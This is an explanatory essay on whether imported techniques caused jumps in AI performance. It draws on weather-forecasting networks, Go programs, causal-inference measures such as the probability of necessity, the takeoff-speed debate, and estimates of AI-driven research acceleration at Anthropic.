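Before the largest systems appeared in weather forecasting, one person showed that an imported method, the graph network, worked. Conventional forecasts divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations of physics on a supercomputer. A graph network instead treats the atmosphere as a set of connected points and learns how conditions at each point affect its neighbours. Researchers had already used such networks to simulate fluids and other materials.

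In a single-author paper, *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks*, Keisler (2022) trained a graph neural network to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. Feeding each prediction back into the network extends the forecast to several days. Training took about five and a half days on a single GPU. The forecasts improved on earlier machine-learned ones and were comparable to those of the American and European weather services.

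In that comparison, Keisler scored all the forecasts on a coarse one-degree grid, about 110 kilometres at the equator, which gives the physical models no credit for finer detail. The network also started from a reconstruction of past weather that forecasters don't have in real time. Still, Keisler needed only one GPU to show that the method was competitive.

The large companies then did better. Huawei's Pangu-Weather used a Transformer adapted from image recognition, and its developers trained each of four networks for about two weeks on 192 GPUs. Google DeepMind's GraphCast used a graph network like Keisler's, but on a quarter-degree grid with 16 times as many points. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) reports that GraphCast beat the European centre's main forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. Training took about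 four weeks on 32 chips, roughly 160 times as many chip-days as Keisler used. The extra resources made the method more detailed and more accurate, but Keisler had already shown that it worked.

These systems all learned from ERA5, an hourly reconstruction of the world's past weather that the European centre publishes for free. The shared data can't easily explain the differences between them, but it may well explain why they all succeeded. The centre made ERA5 by combining decades of observations with its own physical model, so even Keisler's one-person project relied on a very large public investment.

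The shared data also makes it easier to compare network designs, and no single imported design has consistently performed best. In *Comparing and Contrasting Deep Learning Weather Prediction Backbones on Navier-Stokes and Atmospheric Dynamics* (2024), Karlbauer, Maddix and colleagues compared several designs with similar parameter counts and the same training procedure. An image Transformer and a convolutional LSTM did well on short and medium forecasts, while designs that represent the Earth as a sphere, including GraphCast's, were more stable over a simulated year. In *Exploring the design space of deep-learning-based weather forecasting systems* (2024), Siddiqui, Kossaifi and colleagues found that designs tied to a fixed grid, such as image networks, outperformed graph networks. GraphCast's success is therefore better evidence for the value of learning from ERA5 than for the value of graph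 networks.

Replications on small budgets support the same conclusion. Couairon, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained *ArchesWeather* for a few GPU-days on a 1.5-degree grid. The average of four such models had lower errors than the European centre's main physical forecast at that resolution.

The established services have since adopted the method. The European centre put its own machine-learned system into operation in February 2025 and reported gains of up to 20 per cent over its physical model on some measures. In December 2025 the American agency NOAA followed with a system built by retraining GraphCast on its own data. Both services kept their physical models running, and the new systems still took their starting conditions from conventional analysis of observations, a part of the established services' work that the newcomers have not replaced.

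### Go networks before AlphaGo

Go offers a smaller version of the same test. In December 2014, ten months before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, Clark and Storkey of the University of Edinburgh published *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*. Their network consistently beat GnuGo without searching ahead, and it won some games against Fuego, a stronger program that used Monte Carlo tree search. Two people could therefore make the imported technique work, but not well enough to overtake the best programs.

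Later that month, Maddison, Huang and colleagues published *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their larger network predicted 55 per cent of experts' moves and beat GnuGo in 97 per cent of games. But their result isn't independent evidence, because two of the four authors, Aja Huang and David Silver, later led the work on AlphaGo.

Facebook's program, Darkforest, is more informative. Tian and Zhu, who wrote it, combined a convolutional network with tree search. They had the imported technique and worked for a rich company, but their program only reached about the level of the old leaders, Zen and Crazy Stone. DeepMind's version of AlphaGo without a value network had the same two main ingredients, and its rating was nearly 500 points above Crazy Stone's. Some of AlphaGo's lead therefore probably came from better training, engineering and hardware, not just from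 adding a move-suggesting network.

### Objections to comparing organisations

Talented people choose both their methods and their employers. If the ablest researchers adopt a promising method early, a small team's success shows that the method can work without much money, but not that it can work without exceptional talent. Keisler's result, for example, may have depended heavily on his own ability. AlQuraishi makes a similar point about AlphaFold 2, arguing that even DeepMind would probably have achieved something different with other people.

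Following one group before and after it adopts a method removes much of this problem, so the change from trRosetta to RoseTTAFold is more persuasive than a comparison between Baker's group and DeepMind. It also helps if many unconnected teams succeed with the method, as they did in weather forecasting. Neither solves the problem completely, since groups also hire people and learn new skills in the meantime.

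People who replicate a result also have the advantage of knowing it is possible. Baker's group started with a list of five ideas that had worked, whereas DeepMind had to find them among many that had not. AlQuraishi argues that AlphaFold 2 turned much of the remaining work on protein structure from science into engineering, because researchers now knew a solution existed. RoseTTAFold and OpenFold therefore show how much effort it takes to use the design, but not how much it took to discover it. Work that came before the jump did not have this advantage. Xu published the move from contacts to distances a few weeks before the 2018 results came out, and Keisler's paper came ten months before GraphCast's.

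Published figures for compute usually leave out failed experiments. The Oxford post estimates that repeating AlphaFold 2's final training run on rented chips would have cost between $25,000 and $200,000, but that the whole project probably used several million dollars' worth of compute. If so, an academic group that could afford the final run might still have been unable to afford the experiments needed to find the design. A faster cluster would also have let DeepMind test in hours what took Baker's group a month.

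AlQuraishi adds that outsiders would hear only about the polished result, however many approaches DeepMind had tried. Small teams leave out their failures too. Keisler's five and a half days cover only the final model, so the 160-fold difference from GraphCast is between two training runs and excludes the rest of the research in each project.

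## Estimating what would have happened without the import

In 2018 DeepMind and Jinbo Xu both began to predict the distances between amino acids, apparently independently. If DeepMind had stayed out of protein structure, the idea would still have reached the field that year. So a method can account for all of a system's gain and still have little effect on when a record is set, if a rival was months away from using it too. An ablation can't reveal this, because it only tests the system itself.

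In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Paul Holland (1986) distinguished measuring the effects of a known cause from looking for the cause of a known effect. An ablation measures the effects of a cause. Someone who asks why the Go record jumped in 2015 is looking for the cause of an effect, and Holland thought answers to such questions were always open to revision. For example, people say that bacteria cause a disease, then learn that the bacteria's toxins cause it, and then that certain chemical reactions do.

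Holland also pointed out that nobody can observe the same thing both with and without a cause. Engineers work around this by assuming that a program will behave tomorrow as it did today, so they can run it with a part and then without it. Historians can't do this because the events they study happened only once. An effect is always relative to some alternative, so historians also need to specify what "without the import" means. In Go, it could mean that only DeepMind didn't use neural networks, or that nobody used them.

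The outcome also needs a date. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, note that since everybody dies, we can never say that a person would never have died without some exposure. Most AI records are similar. Few people would argue that no program would ever have beaten a professional at Go without DeepMind, but it is unclear whether one would have done so by the end of 2016.

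Finally, the researcher has to choose what stays the same in the imagined history. Dawid and Musio describe lawsuits in which American states sought health costs from tobacco companies that had kept quiet about the dangers of smoking. If the companies had disclosed the dangers, people might have given up smoking and lived longer, which could have cost the health services more. The states' claim seems to require a world in which people are healthier but live no longer. Dawid and Musio call this sort of choice "a matter of imagination rather than science". In AI the difficult choice is usually about funding, such as whether the imagined history should include a cluster that a sponsor bought because of the method's early success.

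### Pre-emption

Philosophers call it pre-emption when a cause has a substitute waiting. *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of two assassins who take aim at a dictator. Assassin A fires and kills the dictator, and assassin B, seeing A pull the trigger, holds fire. If A had not fired, B would have, so the death didn't depend on A, even though A plainly caused it.

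The philosopher David Lewis dealt with such cases by following the chain of events. By the time A's bullet is in the air, B has given up, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on A. Lewis counted A's action as a cause because a chain of dependence leads from it to the death, while none leads from B's action.

An ablation tests whether a finished system depends on a technique. AlphaGo, once built, certainly needed its networks. But Facebook and the developer of Zen were pursuing the same goal, and no experiment on AlphaGo can show whether they would have reached it, so the best available answer is a probability.

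### The probability of necessity

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the quantity we need here. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, call it the probability of necessity, or PN. For a field that imported a method and then had a jump, it is

PN = P(no jump without the import | the field imported the method and had a jump)

Nobody can measure this directly, because it concerns a history that did not happen. But Tian and Pearl show that data on comparable cases limit it to a range:

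(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is the share of importing fields that had a jump, and p₀ is the share of other fields that had one. If p₀ is larger than p₁, the lower bound is zero.

In an invented example with 40 fields, 20 imported a method, and 12 of those had a jump within three years. Of the 20 that did not import it, 3 had a jump. So p₁ is 0.60, p₀ is 0.15, and the lower bound is (0.60 − 0.15)/0.60 = 0.75. The upper bound is 1.

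The range exists because we don't know which importing fields would have had a jump anyway. Judging by the other group, about 3 of the 20 would have. If those 3 are among the 12 that did have a jump, the import caused 9 of the 12 jumps, or 75 per cent. But if the import drew researchers away from a better idea that was about to work, the 3 could be among the 8 importing fields that had no jump. In that case, all 12 jumps depended on the import. If we assume that importing the method never prevents a jump (monotonicity), PN is exactly 0.75.

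The lower bound also equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk ratio p₁/p₀, which is 4 in this example. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often used a ratio above 2 as a test of legal responsibility, because a ratio that high puts PN above one half. Dawid and Musio warn that a ratio below 2 doesn't put PN below one half. If 8 of the other fields had jumped instead of 3, the ratio would be 1.5, but PN could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1.

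The 0.75 is uncertain because forty fields is a small sample. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the lower bound runs from 0.25 to 0.92. The 0.75 is also an average over fields of this kind, so it applies to a particular field only if that field resembles the others in whatever affects the chance of a jump.

Forecasters often need a different number, the probability that the method would cause a jump in a field that hasn't tried it. Tian and Pearl call this the probability of sufficiency. With the same invented data, it lies between 0.53 and 0.71.

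### When money went to the same fields

These bounds assume that, without the import, the importing fields would have done no better than the others. This assumption fails if the importing fields also received more funding. Suppose that, before any field imported the technique, sponsors had sharply raised funding in 16 of the importing fields and only 4 of the others.

| Invented fields with a jump | Imported the method | Did not import it |
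|---|---|---|
| Funding rose | 12 of 16 | 3 of 4 |
| Funding stayed flat | 0 of 4 | 0 of 16 |
| All fields | 12 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The bottom row is the same as before. But among fields with new money, three-quarters of those that imported the method had a jump, and so did three-quarters of those that didn't. No field without new money had one. Since every jump among the importers came in a field with new money, we use the top row. It gives PN a lower bound of (0.75 − 0.75)/0.75 = 0 and an upper bound of 0.25/0.75, or one third. The original calculation gave a lower bound of 0.75.

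Tian and Pearl also give a correction for this kind of bias, which is valid if importing never prevents a jump:

PN = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ + (p₀ − q)/r

Here q is the share of all fields that would have had a jump if none had imported the method, and r is the share that both imported it and had a jump. Twenty of the 40 fields had new money, and three-quarters of those would have had a jump without the method, so q is 15/40, or 0.375. Twelve of the 40 fields imported the method and had a jump, so r is 0.30. The correction is (0.15 − 0.375)/0.30 = −0.75, which cancels the original 0.75.

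Splitting the fields by funding is only right if the money came before the method was tried. If sponsors funded a field because an early trial of the method had gone well, the funding is one of the method's effects, and comparing well-funded fields with each other would hide that effect. The dates of grants and chip orders therefore matter as much as their size. A list of real fields would probably also miss some failures, because researchers who import a method without success often publish nothing. The method would then look more effective than it was.

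### How many years earlier the jump came

Usually there is only one jump to explain and no list of comparable fields, so it is more practical to estimate how many more years the rest of the field would have needed to reach the same level. Suppose a field's best score is 50 out of 100 and has been rising by 2 points a year when a team using an imported method scores 70. At that rate, the rest of the field would have needed another 10 years to reach 70.

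| Assumption about everybody else | Years until they reach 70 |
|---|---|
| They go on gaining 2 points a year | 10 |
| They go on cutting the error by 4 per cent a year | 12.5 |
| More people join, and they gain 4 points a year | 5 |
| The old methods level off at 65 | Never |
| A rival imports the method after 18 months, scores 66 and then gains 2 points a year | 3.5 |

Every row uses the same scores from before and after the jump. The estimate is only as good as the reasons for the assumed trend, so a single figure given without those reasons is of very little use.

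AI Impacts would also measure the jump as the 10 years in the top row, which people easily mistake for the time that would have passed without the winning team. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, by Alcock and Brown in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts puts it more than a hundred years ahead of the trend set by ships. But a newspaper had offered a large prize and several other crews were preparing to fly, so without Alcock and Brown the wait would probably have been much closer to one year than to a hundred. Any other crew would still have needed an aeroplane to set the record.

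Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903 without affecting the record, because they couldn't yet fly far enough. To estimate the date of the first crossing, a forecaster should have extrapolated the range of aeroplanes rather than the speed of ships. A researcher studying an imported technique should similarly look at how fast the technique itself was improving, both in its original field and in early trials whose results were too weak to set a record. In Go, one measure of this improvement was the share of experts' moves that a network could predict.

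For some jumps, no competitor was close to achieving the same thing. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic worked for about a month in 1858, and a second one wasn't working until eight years later, mostly for lack of support. Cyrus Field, a businessman, led all five attempts and put in a lot of his own money. Without him, the wait could easily have been years longer.

If it is unclear whether a rival would have turned up, the estimate can combine several rows of the table. Suppose there was a 60 per cent chance of the rival in the last row and a 40 per cent chance that the field would have gone on gaining 2 points a year. The average delay is then 0.6 × 3.5 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.1 years. The probability that the field needed the winning team's import to reach 70 is 1 for a deadline of three years, 0.4 for five years and 0 for twelve.

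### How soon somebody else would have imported it

The chance of a rival is the hardest of these numbers to judge. Sociologists have studied the related question of how often people make the same discovery independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases, including calculus and natural selection. They argued that an invention becomes nearly inevitable once a culture has the ingredients for it.

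Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that scientists often drop a line of work when they learn that somebody else has finished it. Many discoveries with one known author would therefore have been made by someone else if that author had been slower. A list of simultaneous discoveries leaves out the scientists who stopped.

A long list of discoveries made by more than one person is still weak evidence that any given discovery was inevitable. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded men who each reach for one of a thousand apples. On average, chance alone leads two men to the same apple 184 times and three men 61 times. These figures are close to those in Merton's collection, which had 179 discoveries made by two people and 51 made by three. Yet in Price's model, only 264 of the 632 apples that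 anybody reaches for are chosen by more than one man. The other 58 per cent would have stayed on the tree without the one man who reached for them.

The wait for a second discoverer varies widely. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876, but nobody rediscovered the laws of inheritance that Gregor Mendel published in 1866 until 1900. Because the general record can't show how long the wait would have been for a particular technique, the researcher needs a dated list of the groups that were already trying it before the jump became public.

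When DeepMind announced AlphaGo's victory in January 2016, others were already applying neural networks to Go. Clark and Storkey had published their network, Facebook had Darkforest, and the developer of Zen was reportedly trying a network too. Somebody else would therefore very likely have had a strong program with neural networks within a year or so. It is much less clear that this program would have played at AlphaGo's level, given how far behind Darkforest was. In protein structure prediction, AlphaFold 2's wide lead over its rivals suggests that an equivalent system would have taken longer to appear.

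### Whether to suspect new money or a new idea

When there is little such evidence, people rely on their view of what usually causes jumps. Paul Christiano, who offered the prize for a crossed test of chess engines, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, have argued about this for years. They mainly argue about whether AI as a whole will improve abruptly, but their arguments are also relevant to the causes of past jumps.

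Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse version of a valuable technology usually comes before the good one. If better performance is worth a lot, many people will be working on it and will already have found most of the easy gains. Large jumps should therefore happen mainly where few people were trying or where investment suddenly rose. Brundage's point about the large team and the hardware behind AlphaGo fits this view.

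AI Impacts' data give this view some support. The group looked separately at secondary features of products, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, which are seldom the main thing buyers want. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the others. In 1918, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles up, when the previous record was about one mile. It was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city, so earlier armies may have been able to build one but seen no point. Programmers had worked on chess for decades, and progress was so smooth that the four-year jump of 2008 stands out. Even NNUE, a successful import, improved Stockfish by little more than a year of its usual progress.

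Yudkowsky gives more weight to ideas that change what resources can achieve. Sorting is a simple example. Insertion sort, which puts each item into its place in turn, needs about 250 billion comparisons to sort a million items in random order. Merge sort, which John von Neumann wrote down in 1945, needs about 20 million. Spending more money on insertion sort would have been a very poor substitute for merge sort, because ten times the computing power lets insertion sort handle a list only about 3 times as long, while merge sort can handle one nearly 10 times as long.

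Yudkowsky's most dramatic example is nuclear weapons. According to AI Impacts, explosives took about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT by weight, and the first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. No amount of spending on chemistry could have produced that increase. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky stressed that AlphaGo Zero played better than its predecessors with a simpler design and without centuries of human knowledge of Go. He also points to humans, who have built a technological civilisation with brains only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees.

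All three have decent replies. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before, and AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. AlphaGo Zero trained on 4.9 million games against itself, and AlphaGo Master had already made most of the gain with human games. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so the human case resembles a field in which nobody had been trying.

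The reply about the Manhattan Project is the weakest of these. The American government spent the money because physicists had discovered fission, and it would have had no reason to do so otherwise.

The smooth trends are also compatible with Yudkowsky's view, because turning an idea into better performance takes money and further work, which can spread the gain from a single insight over many years. For example, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as compute budgets increased.

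Both views are too easy to apply after the fact, because almost any jump has an idea behind it and one can nearly always say that too few people had been trying. Testing Christiano's view requires measuring how much effort went into the field before the jump. BERT's sudden gain on MS MARCO fits his view poorly, since the contest already had strong entries. But BERT's pretraining brought a large investment of Google's compute to the contest along with the method. An imported technique often brings another field's spending with it, so the receiving field's own budget is a poor measure of the money behind the jump.

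The starting assumption matters most when there is little other evidence. Suppose one observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the method was what the field had been missing, and another thinks 50 per cent. They then learn that one person had already made the method competitive on a single GPU, as Keisler did in weather forecasting. Both consider this six times as likely if the method was what the field had been missing than if it was not. Their estimates rise to 60 and 86 per cent. A second, independent result of the same strength would raise them to 90 and 97 per cent.

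## Judging an attribution when the developer publishes little

Judging whether an imported technique caused a jump in performance requires facts about compute, dates and earlier attempts, but the leading AI developers have published few such facts since about 2024. DeepMind listed the processors used for AlphaGo and the rating of every weakened version. Companies that now sell language models seldom disclose a new model's training compute, data or ablations, partly because rivals could use the information. Outsiders have to infer causes from test scores, release dates, prices and whatever else the company lets them see.

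Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one example. Stanford CRFM's December 2025 *Anthropic Transparency Report* scores the company zero on disclosing its main sources of user data for training. The closest disclosure the assessors found was a passage naming broad types of data, such as public web pages and material from paid contractors.

Compute is a little easier to estimate. OpenAI has disclosed the total electric power of its data centres, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts that into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. The estimate for Anthropic is less certain. But even an exact count of a company's chips wouldn't show how the company divided them among training a particular model, running experiments and serving customers.

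### Reinforcement learning and reasoning models

The most important recently imported technique is reinforcement learning, which rewards a program when its actions succeed so that it repeats them more often. DeepMind had used it for Atari games and Go. Developers of language models first used it mainly to make answers more agreeable to people. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, developers make such reasoning models by pretraining a model on text as usual, then adding a stage of reinforcement learning on difficult problems.

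OpenAI published charts of o1's accuracy against compute but left the amounts of compute off the axis. Ho and Berg therefore estimated the benefit from outside in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They measured it as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more pretraining compute OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Ordinary models tend to score higher with more pretraining compute, so Ho and Berg could convert o1's score into an amount of compute. For example, if ten times the compute usually adds 15 points to a score, and o1 is 15 points ahead of GPT-4o, the gain is tenfold. They found a roughly tenfold gain on three tests, one in science and two in mathematics.

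The estimate treats GPT-4o as the old-method version of o1. If OpenAI also improved the underlying model or its data in the meantime, the tenfold gain includes those improvements. All three tests also have answers that a computer can check, and this kind of training works best on such tasks. The gain could be much smaller for writing an essay or managing a project.

Reasoning models also cost more to run. When OpenAI released the full o1 to developers in December 2024, its list price per token was six times GPT-4o's, and customers also paid for the hidden reasoning. The alternative in Ho and Berg's comparison is an ordinary model with ten times the pretraining compute. If its developer increased model size and data equally, it would be about 3.2 times as large and cost about 3.2 times as much per token. A reasoning model that keeps the old size but writes ten times as much text per answer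 costs ten times as much per answer. The reasoning model is cheaper to train but more expensive to use, and a figure for pretraining alone leaves out the cost of using it.

The compute used for each answer also complicates the attribution. In OpenAI's charts, o1's accuracy on a mathematics contest rises from about 20 to 80 per cent as that compute grows about a hundredfold. Reinforcement learning made the model able to use the extra compute, but its score still depends on how much it uses.

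Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for the effect in the overall trend by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and testing how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures, two straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher, and their scores rose two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves fitted individual measures nearly as well. Heavier reinforcement learning, more compute per answer and written-out reasoning also arrived within the same few months, so the dates can't separate their effects.

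The fourth measure, an index built from machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. A model gets only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on this setting. A general cause, such as larger pretraining runs, should have sped up progress on this index too, so the exception is some evidence that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration on the other measures. The evidence is limited because the index covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

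### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress on this index.

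The size of the acceleration depended on where Anthropic placed the break in the trend. With the break at Opus 4.5, the index rose by 15.5 points a year before it and 28.8 points a year after it, 1.9 times as fast. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, the index rose by 67.4 points a year after it, 4.3 times the rate before it. That higher rate mostly reflects the single step to Mythos Preview.

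One possible cause was an unusually large training run. Todd points out that Mythos cost customers about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. Training it would then have taken about 5 times as much compute if the amount of data stayed the same, or about 25 times as much if the data grew in proportion to the model. Prices also reflect demand and profit margins, so both figures are uncertain. If this explanation is right, later models should return to the old rate of improvement, because a company can't keep increasing compute that quickly.

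Analysts also asked whether the choice of tests had exaggerated the jump. An outside estimate put Mythos Preview on the existing trend in Epoch AI's public version of the index. The estimate was made by rescaling Anthropic's own scores, so it wasn't an independent check. The main difference was the comparison group, which included models from OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic's earlier ones. Anthropic had been behind on the public index, so the jump may just have been Anthropic catching up.

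METR's time horizon could have provided a separate test, but Todd had only a prediction of it, based on Anthropic's index. The prediction implied that Mythos Preview would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about 40 hours, which is longer than METR's longest task, at 30 hours.

The third suggestion was that Anthropic's own AI had sped up its research. In informal polls, staff said that Opus 4.6 made them about twice as productive and Mythos Preview about four times. The larger figure doesn't help explain the jump, because only earlier models could have helped much in developing Mythos Preview. Todd also cited a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that Mythos really multiplied labour productivity by about 1.6, which Todd converted into progress about 1.2 times as fast. Making six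 months of progress in two months would require progress three times as fast. Todd therefore thought that catching up or a large training run was a more likely cause.

Anthropic agreed that AI assistance was not the cause. In the model's system card, a document that developers publish with a new model, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It based this on interviews with the people who had made the advances, and said the details were too sensitive to publish. Outsiders therefore had Anthropic's claim that better methods had helped, but no ablation or even a description of the methods.

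The next models at first seemed to support the idea that the jump was a one-off. Opus 4.7 fell on the trend from before Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses an internal model that Anthropic described in August 2026 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, a later Mythos model, but without a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The internal model scored 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index, or about a month of progress, though Mowshowitz suspected that the index understated its abilities.

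Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that by November Anthropic's public models alone could still fit a single step in performance, with the same rate of progress before and after. Newer internal models don't fit that pattern, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. An analyst who had only the released models could therefore mistake a faster rate of progress for a single step.

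### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The figure of 1.9 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. AI assistance isn't an imported technique in the sense used so far, but the problem of attribution is the same.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the terms of METR's work at Anthropic. METR's team, the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, spent eleven weeks there between August and October. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

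The main comparison is between progress since October 2025 and progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on its own index | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

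METR says its figure may be lower when it includes other developers because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR also warned that Anthropic's relatively slow growth before October 2025 could have inflated the estimate. The catching-up explanation for Mythos Preview therefore applies here too.

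METR is more certain about training compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, and that growth is part of the old trend, so it would have had to grow faster than before to cause an acceleration.

Suppose training compute normally grows fourfold a year, and better methods and data make each unit of it 2.8 times as effective each year, the rates reported earlier for the industry as a whole. If the index rises in step with the logarithm of the combined improvement, and methods and data keep improving at the old rate, compute would have to grow roughly 35-fold in a year to make progress 1.9 times as fast. Growth like that would be hard to miss in a company's records. METR had internal data on training compute,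 so it could check directly what Todd had to infer from prices.

Estimating how much AI contributed is much harder. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, so the 80 per cent applies to October 2026, not the whole year. This requires the other causes to have faded while AI's contribution grew. That is possible because the models improved a great deal over the year, but we can't tell from scores alone whether it happened or a single cause lasted throughout.

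METR had no decisive evidence on this point, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. EconoTimes reports that AI systems had not yet carried out major model-training tasks independently. In informal polls, some staff estimated that AI made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR gave those answers little weight because respondents had not thought about them for long.

METR also says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. This makes the assessment more useful than a company's unsupported statement, but readers still can't check the 80 per cent estimate. METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another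 evaluator might have reached a different figure from the same documents.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tests the claim by estimating how much more productive AI would have to make researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. Capabilities depend on training compute and methods, so if training compute grows at its old rate, Cotra estimates that methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for capabilities to rise twice as fast. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these are about equally important and the compute for experiments does not increase, labour productivity must rise by the square of the speed-up in methods. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra puts this rise at 4 to 9 times, and at perhaps 10 times today because good ideas become harder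 to find.

Other estimates of the help required differ widely. In July, METR (2026) published a guess that making researchers about 3.5 times as productive would double the overall effect on research and development. In April, Anthropic had estimated that doubling its rate of progress would take a productivity gain of roughly 40 times, about ten times the fourfold gain its staff reported. The definitions of progress aren't identical, but the estimates differ so much that even an accurate survey of productivity couldn't confirm the 80 per cent.

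### Research compute as a rival cause

Training compute goes into the models themselves, but laboratories also use compute for experiments that test new ideas. METR's finding about training compute does not rule out faster growth in this research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the omission roughly halves AI's share. The argument uses a simple model from Greenblatt:

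software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Software progress here means improvement in methods, and labour includes work by people and AI. Doubling labour alone makes progress 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. Doubling research compute alone makes it 2^0.45, or about 1.37, times as fast. Doubling both makes it twice as fast, because the exponents add to 1.

If AI makes labour K times as productive, researchers have more ideas to test, and in this model each extra chip becomes K^0.55 times as useful as before. A laboratory that had the right balance of labour and compute should therefore buy more chips or take them from other work. The value of another chip falls as it does so, and returns to its old level when research compute has also grown K-fold. Progress is then K times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55 per cent of the gain and compute 45 per cent.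 Applying this split to METR's 80 per cent attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI's effect on labour and 36 per cent to research compute, with the remaining 20 per cent due to other causes.

The result depends on how much research compute changed in response. The next table applies Tadepalli's model to an invented case in which AI makes labour four times as productive.

| Research compute | Speed of software progress | AI's share of the acceleration | Research compute's share |
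|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on its old trend | 2.1 times | 80% | 0% |
| Twice the old trend | 2.9 times | 57% | 23% |
| Four times the old trend | 4 times | 44% | 36% |

Research compute was presumably already growing before October 2025, so only growth beyond the old trend can explain an acceleration. Tadepalli infers this extra growth from Anthropic's incentives, not its accounts. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, repeats supporting remarks by Anthropic's staff. One researcher said people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see what worked, and another said ideas and compute were the only remaining bottlenecks. These remarks suggest that Anthropic ran more experiments, but they don't show how much compute the experiments used, since small ones can use very little.

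The weakest assumption is that Anthropic can keep adding chips at the same cost. It has to buy them in a tight market or take them from training or paying customers. Todd reported in the spring that the price of renting AI chips had risen 30 per cent in four months, after years of usually falling by about 30 per cent a year, and that Anthropic's revenue was growing extremely fast. Both would have made it expensive to move chips into research.

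Tadepalli accepts that rising costs would leave AI with more of the credit, but calculates that AI would get 80 per cent of the joint gain from AI and research compute only if the cost of extra compute rose steeply, by about 2.5-fold with each doubling. Even then, AI would have 64 per cent of the whole acceleration on METR's figures, because the joint gain is only 80 per cent of it. AI would also get more of the credit if Anthropic had responded slowly, but for AI to get 80 per cent of the joint gain, the company would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds this implausible for a company that thinks constantly about how to allocate its chips.

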